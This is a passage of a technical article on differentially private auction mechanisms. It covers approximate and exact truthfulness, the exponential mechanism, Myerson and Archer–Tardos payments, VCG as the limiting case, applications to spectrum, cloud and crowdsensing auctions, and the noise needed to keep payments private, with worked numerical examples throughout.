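In that market, a buyer has to guess whether the prices are nearly tied to decide whether to lie. No guess is necessary in the example by Nissim and colleagues, where values are slightly above the two possible prices of 0.5 and 1 and bids are not binding. Announcing the low value is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other buyers announce. It lowers the revenue at a price of 1 by exactly 1 and leaves the revenue at 0.5 unchanged, since buyers with either value would buy at that price. The low price therefore becomes more likely for any ε above zero, whatever the others announce, and the buyer loses nothing by lying.

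A low announcement is always at least slightly better for the buyer than an honest one, so predicting that buyers will be honest requires assuming that they don't care about the difference.

How much a buyer gains by lying depends on what the others do. With 100 high-value buyers and ε = 0.1, a buyer gains only about 0.002 by lying alone, but 0.0063 if 50 of the others are already lying. If all 100 lie, each is better off by 0.42 than if all were honest. Since everyone buys at either price, social welfare stays the same and the buyers' whole gain comes out of the seller's revenue.

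With 1,000 such buyers, a lone liar gains less than a trillionth. But if all 1,000 announce the low value, the seller charges 0.5 almost every time and collects half of what she could have. A buyer who then switches to honesty loses less than a trillionth and adds practically nothing to the seller's revenue. A large market makes the mechanism follow the reports more accurately, whether or not they are true, and the seller can't tell from the size of the individual gain which of the two situations she will face.

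### When buyers might ignore a small gain

Lubin and Parkes give two reasons why a designer might tolerate some incentive to lie. Buyers may know little about the other reports, and working out a profitable lie may take a lot of effort. Some people also dislike lying enough to give up a small profit.

These reasons are fairly convincing for a digital-goods auction with many possible prices and binding bids. A buyer who understates risks missing a good purchase, and can't tell which lie would help without knowing everyone else's bids accurately. The reasons are much weaker for the free item, for the auction in which winners pay their own bids, and for the example from Nissim and colleagues. In those cases the best lie is the same whatever the others do, so a buyer can work it out once and use it every time.

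The most a buyer can gain by lying also depends on the amount at stake. At ε = 0.01, someone who could make at most £50 on a piece of software can gain no more than about 50p, too little to justify ten minutes of thought. A telecoms company that could make £1 billion on a licence might gain up to £10 million, and it can afford to hire people to find a profitable lie.

In large markets the seller can also lower ε, and Roth suggests ε = 1/√n for cases in which the best revenue grows in proportion to the number of buyers, n. For a million buyers with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, ε is 0.001, so no buyer can gain more than a thousandth of the largest possible payoff by misstating their value. Lowering ε weakens the guarantee on revenue. In 99% of draws the seller loses at most about 37,000 out of 250,000, or 15%, and with 100 million buyers the loss is below 2%. Both loss figures assume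 honest bids.

That assumption can fail even when each lie is unimportant on its own. Suppose each of the million buyers bids a fifth less than their value. The reports then run from 0 to 0.8, so the best price appears to be 0.4. Only buyers with values of at least 0.5 bid that much, so half of the buyers get a copy and revenue is 200,000 instead of 250,000. The seller loses a fifth of her revenue at any market size, and a bound on a single buyer's gain does not rule this out. Buyers with values between 0.4 and 0.5 miss out on a price they would have accepted because they bid too low. Buyers with higher values each save 0.1.

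A seller could earn more from buyers who ignore small gains from misstating their values than from an exactly truthful sale. *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2021) calculates the extra revenue for a seller who faces one buyer. If revenue falls off quadratically on either side of the best price, the extra revenue is of the order of the gain the buyer ignores, raised to the power 2/3. Leaving aside a constant factor, a buyer who ignores gains of 0.001 brings the seller about 0.01 in extra revenue, ten times as much. The best way to collect this revenue always involves randomising. The result depends on buyers actually ignoring such gains. It also suggests that revenue can be quite sensitive to incentives that look trivial to the buyer.

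Exact truthfulness also has practical benefits that disappear once any lie is even slightly profitable. For example, Lubin and Parkes note that participants need not think about what others will do, and that researchers can treat reports as real preferences. They add that officials who changed how they assign pupils to schools cited fairness, since families no longer gained by gaming the system. In an approximately truthful auction, buyers who can afford advice may still do slightly better than those who follow the instructions.

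Chen, Chong and colleagues, in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the example by Nissim and colleagues. They argue that the outcome and its social welfare are hard to predict, since some buyers may also lie just to keep their values secret. Jia and colleagues, who study auctions that spread through a social network, rule out approximately truthful methods because of the "non-zero incentives to lie" and require honesty to be exactly optimal.

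## Payments that make truthful bidding optimal

Ada exaggerates her value when the winner pays nothing, and she bids 0 when the winner pays their own bid. A charge between zero and the winner's bid can remove both incentives to misreport. In *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, Archer and Tardos derived the required charge when each participant's private information is a single number. They stated their theorem for sellers who report a cost per unit of work, and noted that it also holds for buyers who report a value. Economists call the buyers' version Myerson's lemma, after a 1981 paper by Roger Myerson.

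Hold everyone else's bids fixed and let x(b) be a buyer's chance of winning with a bid of b. Payments that make honesty optimal exist exactly when x(b) never falls as b rises. If that condition holds, the buyer's expected payment for a bid of b must be

p(b) = b × x(b) − (the area under the curve of x between 0 and b),

plus any amount that doesn't depend on the buyer's own bid. This charge is the integral payment. Auctioneers normally set the extra amount to zero, so that a bid of 0 costs nothing.

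The argument needs only two possible values, a low one L and a high one H. A buyer with value H must not gain by bidding L, so the higher bid can cost at most H × (x(H) − x(L)) more than the lower one. A buyer with value L must not gain by bidding H, so the higher bid must cost at least L × (x(H) − x(L)) more. Both conditions can hold only if x(H) is at least as large as x(L), and they then imply that each unit of extra winning chance costs between L and H. As L and H get closer, the price per unit approaches the bid at which the buyer first obtains that extra chance. Adding up the payments for these small increases gives the formula.

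In a second-price auction, a bidder's chance of winning jumps from 0 to 1 at the highest rival bid. Because the whole increase happens at that one bid, the winner pays that amount.

Some sensible-looking rules fail the first condition. Archer and Tardos describe a company that assigns three jobs to two machines of nearly equal speed, always giving the next job to the machine that would finish it sooner. One job is long and the other two are each slightly more than half as long. The faster machine gets the long job and the slower one gets the other two, which add up to more work. The owner of the faster machine can therefore win more work by claiming that it is slightly slower than the other, so no payment scheme can make honesty optimal under this rule. For such scheduling problems, Archer and Tardos randomised the assignment solely to make the expected workload fall steadily as the reported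 cost rose.

The exponential mechanism passes the test because a higher bid always raises a buyer's weight and therefore the buyer's chance of winning. The auctioneer can keep the lottery that provides privacy unchanged and only needs to add the right charge.

### What Ada pays

In the sale to Ada and Ben, with ε = 2, Ada's chance of winning with a bid of b is e^b / (e^b + e^0.5). The area under this curve from 0 to her bid of 0.6 is ln(e^0.6 + e^0.5) − ln(1 + e^0.5), or 0.270. Her bid times her chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.525 = 0.315, and subtracting the area gives an expected payment of 0.045. Since buyers are risk-neutral, the auctioneer can charge Ada 0.045 whether or not she wins, or 0.085 only if she wins.

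| Ada's bid | Chance of winning | Expected payment | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 0 | 0.227 |
| 0.3 | 45.0% | 0.011 | 0.259 |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 0.031 | 0.269 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 52.5% | 0.045 | 0.270 |
| 0.7 | 55.0% | 0.061 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 62.2% | 0.122 | 0.251 |

An honest buyer's payoff is the whole area under the curve, which cannot be negative, so Ada and Ben have a reason to take part. Ben expects to pay 0.031 and come out 0.207 ahead. He expected a loss when the winner had to pay the other bid.

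Truthful bidding is now exactly optimal, but the payoffs near the top of the table are almost equal. Ada loses about 0.001 if she misstates her value by 0.1. Her chance of winning can't rise faster than ε/8 per unit of bid, so a buyer who misstates a value by d loses at most ε × d²/16. At ε = 0.1, even a buyer who values the item at 0 and bids 1 loses less than 0.007. Buyers therefore have no reason to lie, but stricter privacy also gives them less reason to work out their values carefully. Nissim and colleagues' complaint still holds here: under strict privacy, nearly any report does about as well as any other.

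### The general theorem

When a decision has several possible outcomes, such as different sites for a hospital, each participant reports a value between 0 and 1 for every outcome instead of a single number. Huang and Kannan, in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, proved that the exponential mechanism can be exactly truthful for any decision of this kind, provided the score is the reported social welfare W(r), the sum of the reported values for outcome r. One person's report can change W(r) by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1 and the auctioneer draws r with probability proportional to exp(ε × W(r) / 2).

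Their proof starts from a property of this lottery. The entropy of a lottery measures how spread out it is. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's chance times minus the logarithm of that chance. A certain result has an entropy of 0, and N equally likely outcomes have an entropy of ln N. Among all possible lotteries, the exponential mechanism's lottery maximises

expected welfare + (2/ε) × entropy.

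Huang and Kannan call this quantity the free social welfare, after free energy in physics. Gas molecules spread over energy states according to the same exponential formula, with temperature in place of 1/ε, and this distribution minimises free energy.

For Ada and Ben at ε = 2, the sum of welfare and entropy is 0.6 if Ada gets the item for certain. The sum is 1.243 for a coin toss (0.55 + 0.693) and 1.244 for the exponential mechanism (0.5525 + 0.692).

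To prove the property, let P(r) be the mechanism's chance of drawing r and let Z be the total weight, so that P(r) = exp(ε × W(r) / 2) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives W(r) = (2/ε) × (ln P(r) + ln Z). Now take any other lottery, with chances Q(r). Its expected welfare plus (2/ε) times its entropy comes to

(2/ε) × ln Z − (2/ε) × (the sum of Q(r) × ln(Q(r) / P(r)) over all outcomes).

The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one lottery is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same. The exponential mechanism therefore achieves (2/ε) × ln Z, and every other lottery achieves less.

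### From the property to the payment

The auctioneer can now choose each payment so that a buyer's own payoff equals the quantity that the lottery maximises, apart from a part the buyer can't influence. Buyer i's payoff is the expected value of the outcome to i minus i's payment. Huang and Kannan set that payment to

(2/ε) × ln(Z without i) − (the others' expected reported value) − (2/ε) × entropy.

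"Z without i" is the total weight when the auctioneer leaves i's report out of every W(r). Substituting the payment into i's payoff gives the expected total value of the outcome to everyone, counting i's true value, plus (2/ε) × entropy, minus a term that depends only on the others' reports.

If i reports honestly, the auctioneer draws from the lottery that maximises this sum. If i lies, the auctioneer draws from a lottery that maximises the sum for a bidder with different values, so i's payoff is no higher, whatever the others report.

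The proof in Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, also shows exactly how much a bidder loses by lying. The loss is 2/ε times the divergence between the lottery the lie produces and the lottery the truth would have produced. For Ada's bid of 1, the loss is 0.019, the difference between 0.270 and 0.251 in the table.

An honest buyer's payoff simplifies to (2/ε) × ln(Z / Z without i). Reported values are never negative, so adding i's report never lowers a weight. The ratio is therefore at least 1, and the payoff is at least 0. For Ada, Z is e^0.6 + e^0.5 = 3.471 and Z without her is 1 + e^0.5 = 2.649, so the logarithm of the ratio is 0.270, as before. For a single item, the two payment formulas give the same payment.

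Buyers are guaranteed not to lose money only on average, as must be the case in a private auction that reveals its payments. If buyers could never lose money, a buyer who values every outcome at 0 would have to pay 0 in every draw, while a buyer with a positive value would sometimes pay more. Huang and Kannan point out that the chance of a positive payment would then jump from zero to a positive number between adjacent reports, which violates differential privacy for every finite ε. The exact payments also depend on everyone's bids, so the auctioneer has to add noise to them before showing them to anyone.

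### The VCG mechanism as the limit

As ε grows, the entropy term disappears and (2/ε) × ln Z approaches the welfare of the best outcome. The auctioneer then picks the best outcome almost every time. Each buyer pays the loss they impose on the others, which is the most the others could have had without that buyer minus what they get now. This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, and the second-price auction is its single-item version. Without Ada, Ben would get an item worth 0.5 to him, so she pays 0.5.

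| ε | Ada's chance | Ada's price if she wins | Ben's price if he wins | Seller's expected revenue | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.1% | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.085 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.552 |
| 10 | 62.2% | 0.312 | 0.275 | 0.298 | 0.562 |
| 50 | 92.4% | 0.488 | 0.458 | 0.486 | 0.592 |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.600 |

The seller earns little at any ε that offers meaningful privacy. At ε = 2, her expected revenue is 0.075, compared with 0.5 in a second-price auction, while welfare is only about 0.05 lower. Buyers pay only for what their bids add to their chance of winning, and a private lottery gives them most of that chance for free. Ada, for example, would win 37.8% of the time with a bid of 0.

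VCG payments are less obvious when several people share the outcome. Suppose a town will build either a library or a park. Two residents want the library and value it at 0.6 and 0.3, and a third values the park at 0.8. VCG selects the library, since its total value of 0.9 is more than 0.8. Without the first resident, the town would have built the park, and the other two would have received a total value of 0.8 instead of 0.3, so the first resident pays the difference of 0.5. By the same reasoning, the second pays 0.2. The third pays nothing because the town would have built the library without them too.

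With the exponential mechanism at ε = 2, the town has a 52.5% chance of building the library, and the residents' expected payments are 0.045, 0.011 and 0.077. The resident who wants the park now pays the most, because that resident's report changes the lottery's probabilities more than either of the others. The expected payments total 0.133 instead of 0.7.

### Which scores the theorem covers

Each buyer's value must be added to the score without rescaling, because the proof requires the buyer's payoff to equal the quantity that the lottery maximises. Huang and Kannan allow one extension, in which the auctioneer favours some outcomes by multiplying their weights by fixed numbers that she chooses before seeing any reports.

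A revenue score doesn't have this form, so the theorem doesn't apply to McSherry and Talwar's sale of digital copies. The theorem for one-number bids can still make that sale exactly truthful, but the seller collects less in the earlier example. There, the seller could charge 0.5 or 1, ε was 1, and two buyers valued a copy at 1 and 0.5. The first buyer gained 0.061 by bidding 0.5 instead of 1. That buyer's chance of getting a copy is zero for bids below 0.5, 62.2% for bids from 0.5 up to 1, and 100% for a bid of 1. This chance never falls as the bid rises, so an integral payment exists. For a bid of 1, the payment is 0.5 × 0.622 + 1 × 0.378 = 0.689, compared with the 0.75 an honest buyer would pay on average at the posted prices.

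The seller therefore gives the first buyer a discount of 0.061, equal to what the buyer would gain by lying. Her expected revenue is 0.939, compared with 1 if everyone were honest without the discount and 0.622 if the first buyer lied. But she can no longer announce a single price, because each buyer pays an amount that depends on their own bid.

### When the auctioneer can't compute the lottery exactly

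The proof also assumes that the auctioneer samples the outcome from exactly the right probability distribution, which is easy with two possible outcomes but can be impossible in practice with trillions. Huang and Kannan worked through three cases that differ mainly in how hard this sampling is.

A government might choose a few public projects from a longer list, such as hospitals at 3 of 20 possible sites. There are 1,140 combinations, and a computer can list them all. By the accuracy bound for the exponential mechanism, at ε = 0.1 the chosen plan falls short of the best total value by at most 233 in 99% of draws. (Huang and Kannan give a bound half as large, but drawing with ε/2 in the exponent guarantees only the larger one.) If 100,000 residents value the best plan at 0.5 each on average, the shortfall is under 0.5%. The rule is exactly truthful and strictly private. Privacy matters because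 someone who places a high value on a nearby hospital is more likely to be ill. With 10 projects out of 100, there are 17 trillion combinations, too many to list in practice. Computer scientists know no efficient method for this problem in general, with or without privacy.

The second case is a procurement auction in which a government wants to connect k cities with highways as cheaply as possible. Each possible link belongs to a different company, which knows its own cost. The possible outcomes are the k^(k−2) networks that join all the cities without loops, or 100 million networks for ten cities. An efficient algorithm by other researchers picks a network with exactly the required probabilities without listing every network, so the auction stays exactly truthful.

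The payments are harder to compute, because each one depends on the buyer's chance of winning at every other bid. Huang and Kannan use a method by Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins that produces a random payment with the right average. In a simple version, the auctioneer charges Ada her bid of 0.6 if she wins. The auctioneer then picks a random number between 0 and 0.6, reruns the lottery with that number as Ada's bid, and refunds Ada 0.6 if she wins the rerun. The charge averages 0.315 and the refund averages 0.270, so Ada pays 0.045 on average. Neither she nor the auctioneer needs to know her chance of winning at every bid. However, her bill varies more, which may suit a large company better than a household.

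The third case is a sale of n different items, such as oil fields, to n companies that want one each. To draw from the right lottery, the auctioneer would have to sum the weights of all possible assignments. This sum is the permanent of a matrix, which computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can compute exactly. Fast algorithms can approximate it, so the auctioneer assigns items company by company using slightly inaccurate probabilities. These errors let a company gain up to a small amount γ by lying, and they weaken the privacy guarantee to (ε, δ)-privacy, which has a tiny allowance δ. They also reduce welfare by up to a further γ per company.

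This approximate truthfulness is much better than McSherry and Talwar's. Their cap on the gain from lying depends on ε, so an auctioneer who loosens privacy also gives buyers more reason to lie. Here the auctioneer can make γ as small as she likes by using more computing time, without changing ε.

The welfare guarantees are much weaker for highways and oil fields than for hospitals. A network connecting ten cities costs at most 9 if each link costs at most 1, but at ε = 1 the accuracy bound guarantees only that the overspend is at most 46 in 99% of draws. The guarantee is useful only at a much larger ε, and Huang and Kannan show that no private rule can avoid this, even one that isn't truthful.

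The damage from an inexact draw can also be small in practice. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) reports a test of a banner-ad auction that estimated its allocation from a few random samples. Winning chances rose only approximately with the bids, and the auctioneer computed the integral payment from them numerically. For true values from 0.1 to 0.9, the best lie on a grid of bids raised an advertiser's payoff by less than 4%, and usually by much less. With five samples, the auction achieved over 90% of the welfare improvement over a single-winner auction that it achieved with twenty. The test didn't involve privacy, and a gain of a few percent might still lead an advertiser who spends millions to lie.

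### Spectrum, cloud computers and phone sensors

Most applied work has given up the full exponential mechanism because it is too slow. Zhu and Shin, in *Differentially Private and Strategy-Proof Spectrum Auction with Approximate Revenue Maximization*, designed an auction for short-term licences to a radio channel. Two wireless companies can both win if they are far enough apart that their signals don't interfere. The licences are sold repeatedly, so rivals get many chances to infer a company's value.

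Zhu and Shin wanted to maximise revenue rather than welfare, and they used virtual values to avoid the restriction on scores. If the seller knows how values are distributed, the virtual value of v is v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v), where F(v) is the share of buyers with values below v and f(v) is the density at v. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 2v − 1. The expected revenue of any truthful auction equals the expected sum of its winners' virtual values. Scoring outcomes by virtual values therefore maximises a kind of welfare and approximately maximises revenue.

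The published payment for this first design doesn't quite make truthful bidding optimal. It applies the general formula to virtual values and converts the result back into money, which isn't the same as the integral payment when the outcome is random. Suppose Ada and Ben compete for one licence under this rule at ε = 2, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller may also keep the licence. Ada's expected payoff is 0.0352 if she truthfully bids 0.6, but 0.0362 if she bids 0.7. The integral payment would remove this gain, since virtual values rise with the bid.

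Their second design, PASS, does use the integral payment. It draws winners one at a time and, after each draw, removes the companies that conflict with the winner. Each remaining company's chance of being drawn depends exponentially on its virtual value divided by the square root of a number (at most 12) that reflects how many areas it could interfere with. Zhu and Shin prove that, with high probability, revenue is at least a twelfth of the best possible revenue, minus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of bidders. They give a running time proportional to the square of the number of bidders, but this excludes computing the payments, which requires a bidder's chance of winning at every lower bid.

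In simulations with bidders scattered over a square kilometre, PASS usually earned more than DEAR, an earlier private auction that is only approximately truthful, when five channels were for sale. With ten channels, DEAR earned more until there were about 1,000 bidders, and with fifteen, PASS earned more in most cases. PASS also earned more than a truthful auction with no privacy. That comparison is weak evidence of how much revenue privacy costs, because the rival auction sets its prices using only competitors in the same small area and so misses many of the higher bids.

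The privacy results need similar caution. Changing one bid moved the probability of any result by less than about 4% at ε = 0.1 and 16% at ε = 0.5, but these figures are averages over 1,000 runs. The guarantee behind them has δ = 0.25, which would allow an auction to publish every bid in full one time in four.

In *PADS*, Xu, Palanisamy and colleagues applied the same ideas to cloud computing, where providers such as Amazon have sold spare machines to the highest bidders. A company's bid can show rivals how urgent its work is. With m identical machines and n users, the exponential mechanism has to choose among all possible sets of winners. Xu and colleagues rejected it because there are too many sets to list.

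The auctioneer can compute the exact draw and the exact payments from a set of running totals, without listing every possible set of winners. The weight of a set is the product of its members' weights, so the auctioneer can go through the users one by one and keep a total for each number of winners. With 1,000 users and 100 machines this takes about 100,000 steps, so Huang and Kannan's original rule would have been practical in this market.

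Xu and colleagues instead offer two faster rules. PADS-ADP picks winners one at a time and is exactly truthful, with an (ε, δ) guarantee. PADS-DP performs better and has a pure ε guarantee, but it is only approximately truthful. Both came close to VCG in simulations. They also treat a truthful auction's expected revenue as equal to the welfare it creates, which is not true in general. In the sale to Ada and Ben at ε = 2, welfare is 0.552 and revenue is 0.075. Expected revenue should instead be calculated from virtual values, as in Zhu and Shin's auction.

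*Frameworks for Privacy-Preserving Mobile Crowdsensing Incentive Mechanisms* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2017) studies a procurement auction in which a platform pays smartphone owners to collect data. If the platform publishes the winners, one participant can easily infer another's price. In the paper's example, the fifth of five users asks $5 and loses, then asks $3 in the next round and wins, displacing the third user. The third user's price must therefore lie between $3 and $5, and a few more rounds would narrow the range. The price can also reveal roughly where a user is, since the user's cost may depend on the distance to the task.

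Their auction, BidGuard, selects users one at a time at random, favouring those who ask less for the tasks they can cover. With one of their two score functions, the total cost to the users is at most 2t × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) times the lowest possible cost with probability at least 1 − e^−t, where m is the number of tasks. For 20 tasks and a probability of 95%, the bound is about 22 times the minimum, which gives a platform little reassurance. A second version, BidGuard-M, lets users bid on each task separately. Under the simpler score function, its privacy parameter is 2mε, or 4 for 20 tasks and ε = 0.1. In simulations on real data, both versions kept bids private, but at a higher cost than auctions without privacy.

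### Checking a rule from outside

Bidders usually have to trust the auctioneer's claim that a rule is truthful. In *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, Milionis and Pires (2026) asked how a participant could check this claim without seeing inside the rule, citing 2023 allegations by the US Department of Justice as motivation. Their basic test uses the condition that a bidder's chance of winning never falls as the bid rises. It picks a buyer and a set of rival bids at random, gives the rule two different bids from that buyer, and rejects the rule if the higher bid gets less.

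If at least a fraction d of the rule's entries would have to change to make it truthful, the test needs roughly n/d queries to detect this for n buyers, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 buyers and d = 1%, that is about 10,000 queries. Milionis and Pires prove that no test can do much better, and they also give a version that checks the payments. Ruling out every flaw can take a number of queries that doubles with each additional buyer.

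These tests are harder to apply to private auctions because they assume that each query returns the exact allocation probabilities, whereas one run of a private auction shows only who won one random draw. Estimating one winning probability to within roughly one percentage point takes about 2,500 draws, and at a small ε the probabilities at two different bids may differ by less than one point.

### Charging learning agents for the harm they do

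Ng and colleagues use VCG payments to coordinate AI agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where one agent's gain can be another's loss, as with pollution or overfishing. At every step, each agent reports how much it values each possible joint action. A central mechanism picks the action with the highest total reported value and charges each agent for the loss that its report imposes on the others. Ng and colleagues present Huang and Kannan's version of VCG as the way to run such a scheme while keeping the agents' reports private.

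In one example, two agents stand at the entrance to a tunnel that only one can enter. The treasure at the end is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report these values, the first enters, pays 90 and gains 10. If the first agent instead anticipates the charge and reports only its net gain of 10, while the second still reports 90, the second enters, pays 10 and gains 80. The treasure then goes to the agent that values it less.

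The agents therefore have to compute their values in the same way and include future payments. Ng and colleagues define such values and prove that reporting them is each agent's best choice as long as the others report theirs too. This guarantee is weaker than the one for Ada, whose best choice is to be honest even if Ben lies.

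## Keeping the payments private

The exponential mechanism hides the bids by drawing the winner at random, but the payments that make honest bidding optimal are exact functions of those bids. Suppose Ada wins at ε = 2 and the auctioneer charges her 0.0851, the price the formula sets if she pays only when she wins. Ada knows the formula and her own bid of 0.6, so she can find Ben's bid by trying different values until the formula gives that price.

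| Ben's bid | Ada's chance of winning | Her price if she pays only when she wins | Her payment if she pays whether or not she wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.6% | 0.0667 | 0.0431 |
| 0.3 | 57.4% | 0.0778 | 0.0447 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 0.0851 | 0.0447 |
| 0.8 | 45.0% | 0.0957 | 0.0431 |
| 1 | 40.1% | 0.1022 | 0.0410 |

The price Ada pays if she wins always rises with Ben's bid, so a price of 0.0851 is possible only if Ben bid 0.5. If Ada initially thought that bids of 0.3 and 0.5 were equally likely, winning the draw lowers her belief in 0.5 from 50% to 47.8%, and seeing the price then raises it to 100%.

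If Ada pays whether or not she wins, her bill is more ambiguous, because two different bids by Ben can produce the same amount. If 1 on this scale stands for £1 million, a bill to the nearest pound still narrows Ben's bid to two ranges, each about £450 wide, near £301,000 and £500,000.

Outsiders who see this second kind of bill learn mostly about the person who pays it. A payment of 0.0447 means that Ada bid between 0.60 and 0.63, whatever Ben bid. Keeping her bill secret from outsiders would protect Ada but not Ben, because Ada would still see it, and Chen and colleagues point out that the amount a buyer pays reveals information about the other reports. Gao and Tang note that bidders in a sealed-bid first-price auction learn only whether they won or lost. But that auction gives buyers a reason to underbid.

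### Public and private bills

*The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* proposes adding noise drawn from a Laplace distribution to each payment. With scale s, the noise has density e^(−|x|/s) / (2s) at x, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √2 × s. Its absolute value exceeds t × s with probability e^(−t).

When noise of scale s is added to a payment, changing the payment by d changes the density of the noisy payment at any point by a factor of at most e^(d/s). So if one report can change a payment by at most Δ, noise of scale Δ/ε gives a privacy guarantee of ε. Here Δ is at most 1, because every payment lies between 0 and 1. Payments can't exceed 1 because an honest buyer never expects to pay more than the outcome is worth to them, which is at most 1. If payments could be negative, people with no interest in the outcome would lie to collect money.

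The amount of noise depends on who sees the bills:

- **Public payments.** Everyone sees all n payments. One report might change each of them by 1, or n in total, so each payment needs noise of scale n/ε.
- **Private payments.** Each buyer sees only their own bill, which they receive through a secure channel. Only one number can tell a buyer anything about the others, so noise of scale 1/ε is enough.

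Steinke (2022) shows in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* that a noise scale below n/ε would break the privacy guarantee if one person's data could raise all n values by 1 at once.

The figures Huang and Kannan give for the total variance of the payments, of order n^(3/2)/ε in the public case and √n/ε in the private case, are the square roots of that variance. Laplace noise of scale s has variance 2s². With n payments and a scale of n/ε, the total variance is n × 2n²/ε² = 2n³/ε², and its square root is √2 × n^(3/2)/ε. With a scale of 1/ε, the total is 2n/ε² and the square root is √(2n)/ε. Because the noise terms are independent, the square root is also the standard deviation of the total noise in the seller's revenue.

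| 100 buyers, ε = 1 | Public payments | Private payments |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the noise on each payment | 100 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the noise on one payment | 141 | 1.41 |
| Chance that the noise on a payment is larger than 1 | 99% | 37% |
| Total variance | 2,000,000 | 200 |
| Standard deviation added to revenue | 1,414 | 14.1 |

The payments before noise can't add up to more than 100, so in the public case the noise is much larger than the payments. A slightly weaker guarantee helps only a little. Steinke points out that the worst case for n noisy values requires all n noise terms to be positive, which for 100 payments has a chance of 1 in 2^100. If the auctioneer accepts an (ε, δ) guarantee with δ of one in a million, she can use normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 53 instead of 141, but 53 is still far more than any payment.

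### What the noise costs

The auctioneer draws the noise independently of the reports, and its average is zero, so it doesn't change the expected payment for any report. Honesty therefore still maximises a buyer's expected payoff, and honest buyers still don't expect to make a loss.

However, individual bills can be unreasonable. With private payments and noise of scale 1, Ada's bill is more than the item is worth to her in 29% of draws, and the auctioneer pays her in 48%. With 100 buyers and public payments at ε = 1, about half the buyers are billed more than 1 and about half receive more than 1.

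The auctioneer can't fix this by cancelling the negative bills. At a scale of 1, that would raise Ada's average payment from 0.045 to 0.52. Ada's chance of winning is worth only 0.315 to her, so she would stay out of the auction.

It is better to fit the noise to the particular sale. Huang and Kannan's limit of 1 is meant to cover every kind of decision, and they say that specialised schemes might need less noise. In the sale to Ada and Ben, if buyers pay whether or not they win, no change in Ben's bid can move Ada's payment by more than 0.0124, whatever she bids. Private payments with a guarantee of 1 therefore need noise of scale 0.0124 rather than 1, and Ada's bill is between about 0.01 and 0.08 in 95% of draws. The auctioneer has to calculate this limit from all possible bids, because if it depended on the actual bids, the size of the noise would leak information.

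Public payments for a single item also need much less noise than n/ε. A buyer's chance of winning, x, rises with their bid at a rate of at most (ε/2) × x, and the buyer pays for each increase in that chance at the bid where it occurs. Each payment is therefore at most ε/4 times the buyer's chance of winning. Since the chances add up to 1, the payments total at most ε/4, and one report can change them by at most ε/2 in total. If the payments have the same ε as the draw, noise of scale 1/2 is enough for any number of buyers. But with 100 buyers and ε = 1, the average payment is at most 0.0025, so the noise is at least 200 times larger.

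### Why some buyers must risk a loss

If a differentially private auction reveals its payments and guarantees that honest buyers never lose money, it can never charge anyone. A buyer who values every outcome at 0 must pay nothing, and differential privacy doesn't let the probability of charging that buyer rise from zero when their report changes.

An (ε, δ) guarantee barely changes this, because it allows a positive payment with probability at most δ. If δ is one in a million and Ada never pays more than 0.6, the seller collects less than a millionth from her on average.

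*Selling Privacy at Auction* (2010) applies the same argument to an analyst who buys personal data from people whose price for their privacy is a secret. If everyone's price is high, the analyst must never offer a low payment, since nobody should lose by taking part. Differential privacy then rules out that low payment for every other set of prices too. Prices could be arbitrarily high, so this rules out every finite payment.

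Huang and Kannan state their impossibility result for any non-trivial private auction, but their argument works only if someone other than the buyer can see the payment. If only Ada sees her bill, it can depend freely on her own report, which joint differential privacy also allows, so she can pay nothing when she reports 0.

Under the method by Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, Ada pays her bid if she wins and receives the same amount if she wins the rerun, so she never makes a loss. The amounts depend only on her own bid and two private draws, so the bill needs no Laplace noise. Each draw has a privacy guarantee of 1 in this sale, so what Ada sees has a guarantee of 2. She ends up 0.6 ahead if she wins the rerun, which happens 45% of the time, and otherwise breaks even.

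### Sharing one privacy budget

The outcome and the payments both depend on the reports, so their privacy parameters add up, as they would for any two announcements. Steinke compares the total to a monetary budget that a designer divides among the parts of a system.

In the choice of 3 hospital sites out of 20, the accuracy bound allows a shortfall of up to 233 at ε = 0.1. If the auctioneer uses half of that ε for the payments, the bound doubles to 466. If she uses only a tenth, it rises to 259, but the noise on the payments is five times larger than with an even split. The noise doesn't change anyone's average payment, so risk-neutral participants would want almost all of the privacy budget to go to the draw.

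Private payments also lose some of their protection if buyers compare bills. Suppose the draw and each bill have a privacy guarantee of 0.5. Ten buyers who pool their bills see the draw and all ten bills, so the combined guarantee weakens to 5.5.

Chen and colleagues add the noise earlier to avoid a second privacy loss from the payments. In their version of VCG, a group chooses among a few options, and each member values each option at a whole number of dollars up to a maximum M. The auctioneer adds Laplace noise to the total value of each option and picks the option with the highest noisy total. She then publishes the gap between that total and every other noisy total within M of it. Members use these gaps to work out their own payments.

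For example, if the gap between two sites is $4 and a resident values the winning site $6 more than the other, the resident pays $2. Nobody pays more than the chosen option is worth to them. The outcome and the gaps come from the same noisy totals, so a single ε covers both.

The scale of this noise is M times the number of options, divided by ε. With two sites, a maximum of $10 and ε = 1, the scale is $20. It doesn't grow with the number of residents, so it hardly matters in a town of 100,000. With 1,140 combinations of hospital sites, the scale would be $11,400. The method therefore suits large groups with few options.

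### Buyers who dislike risk

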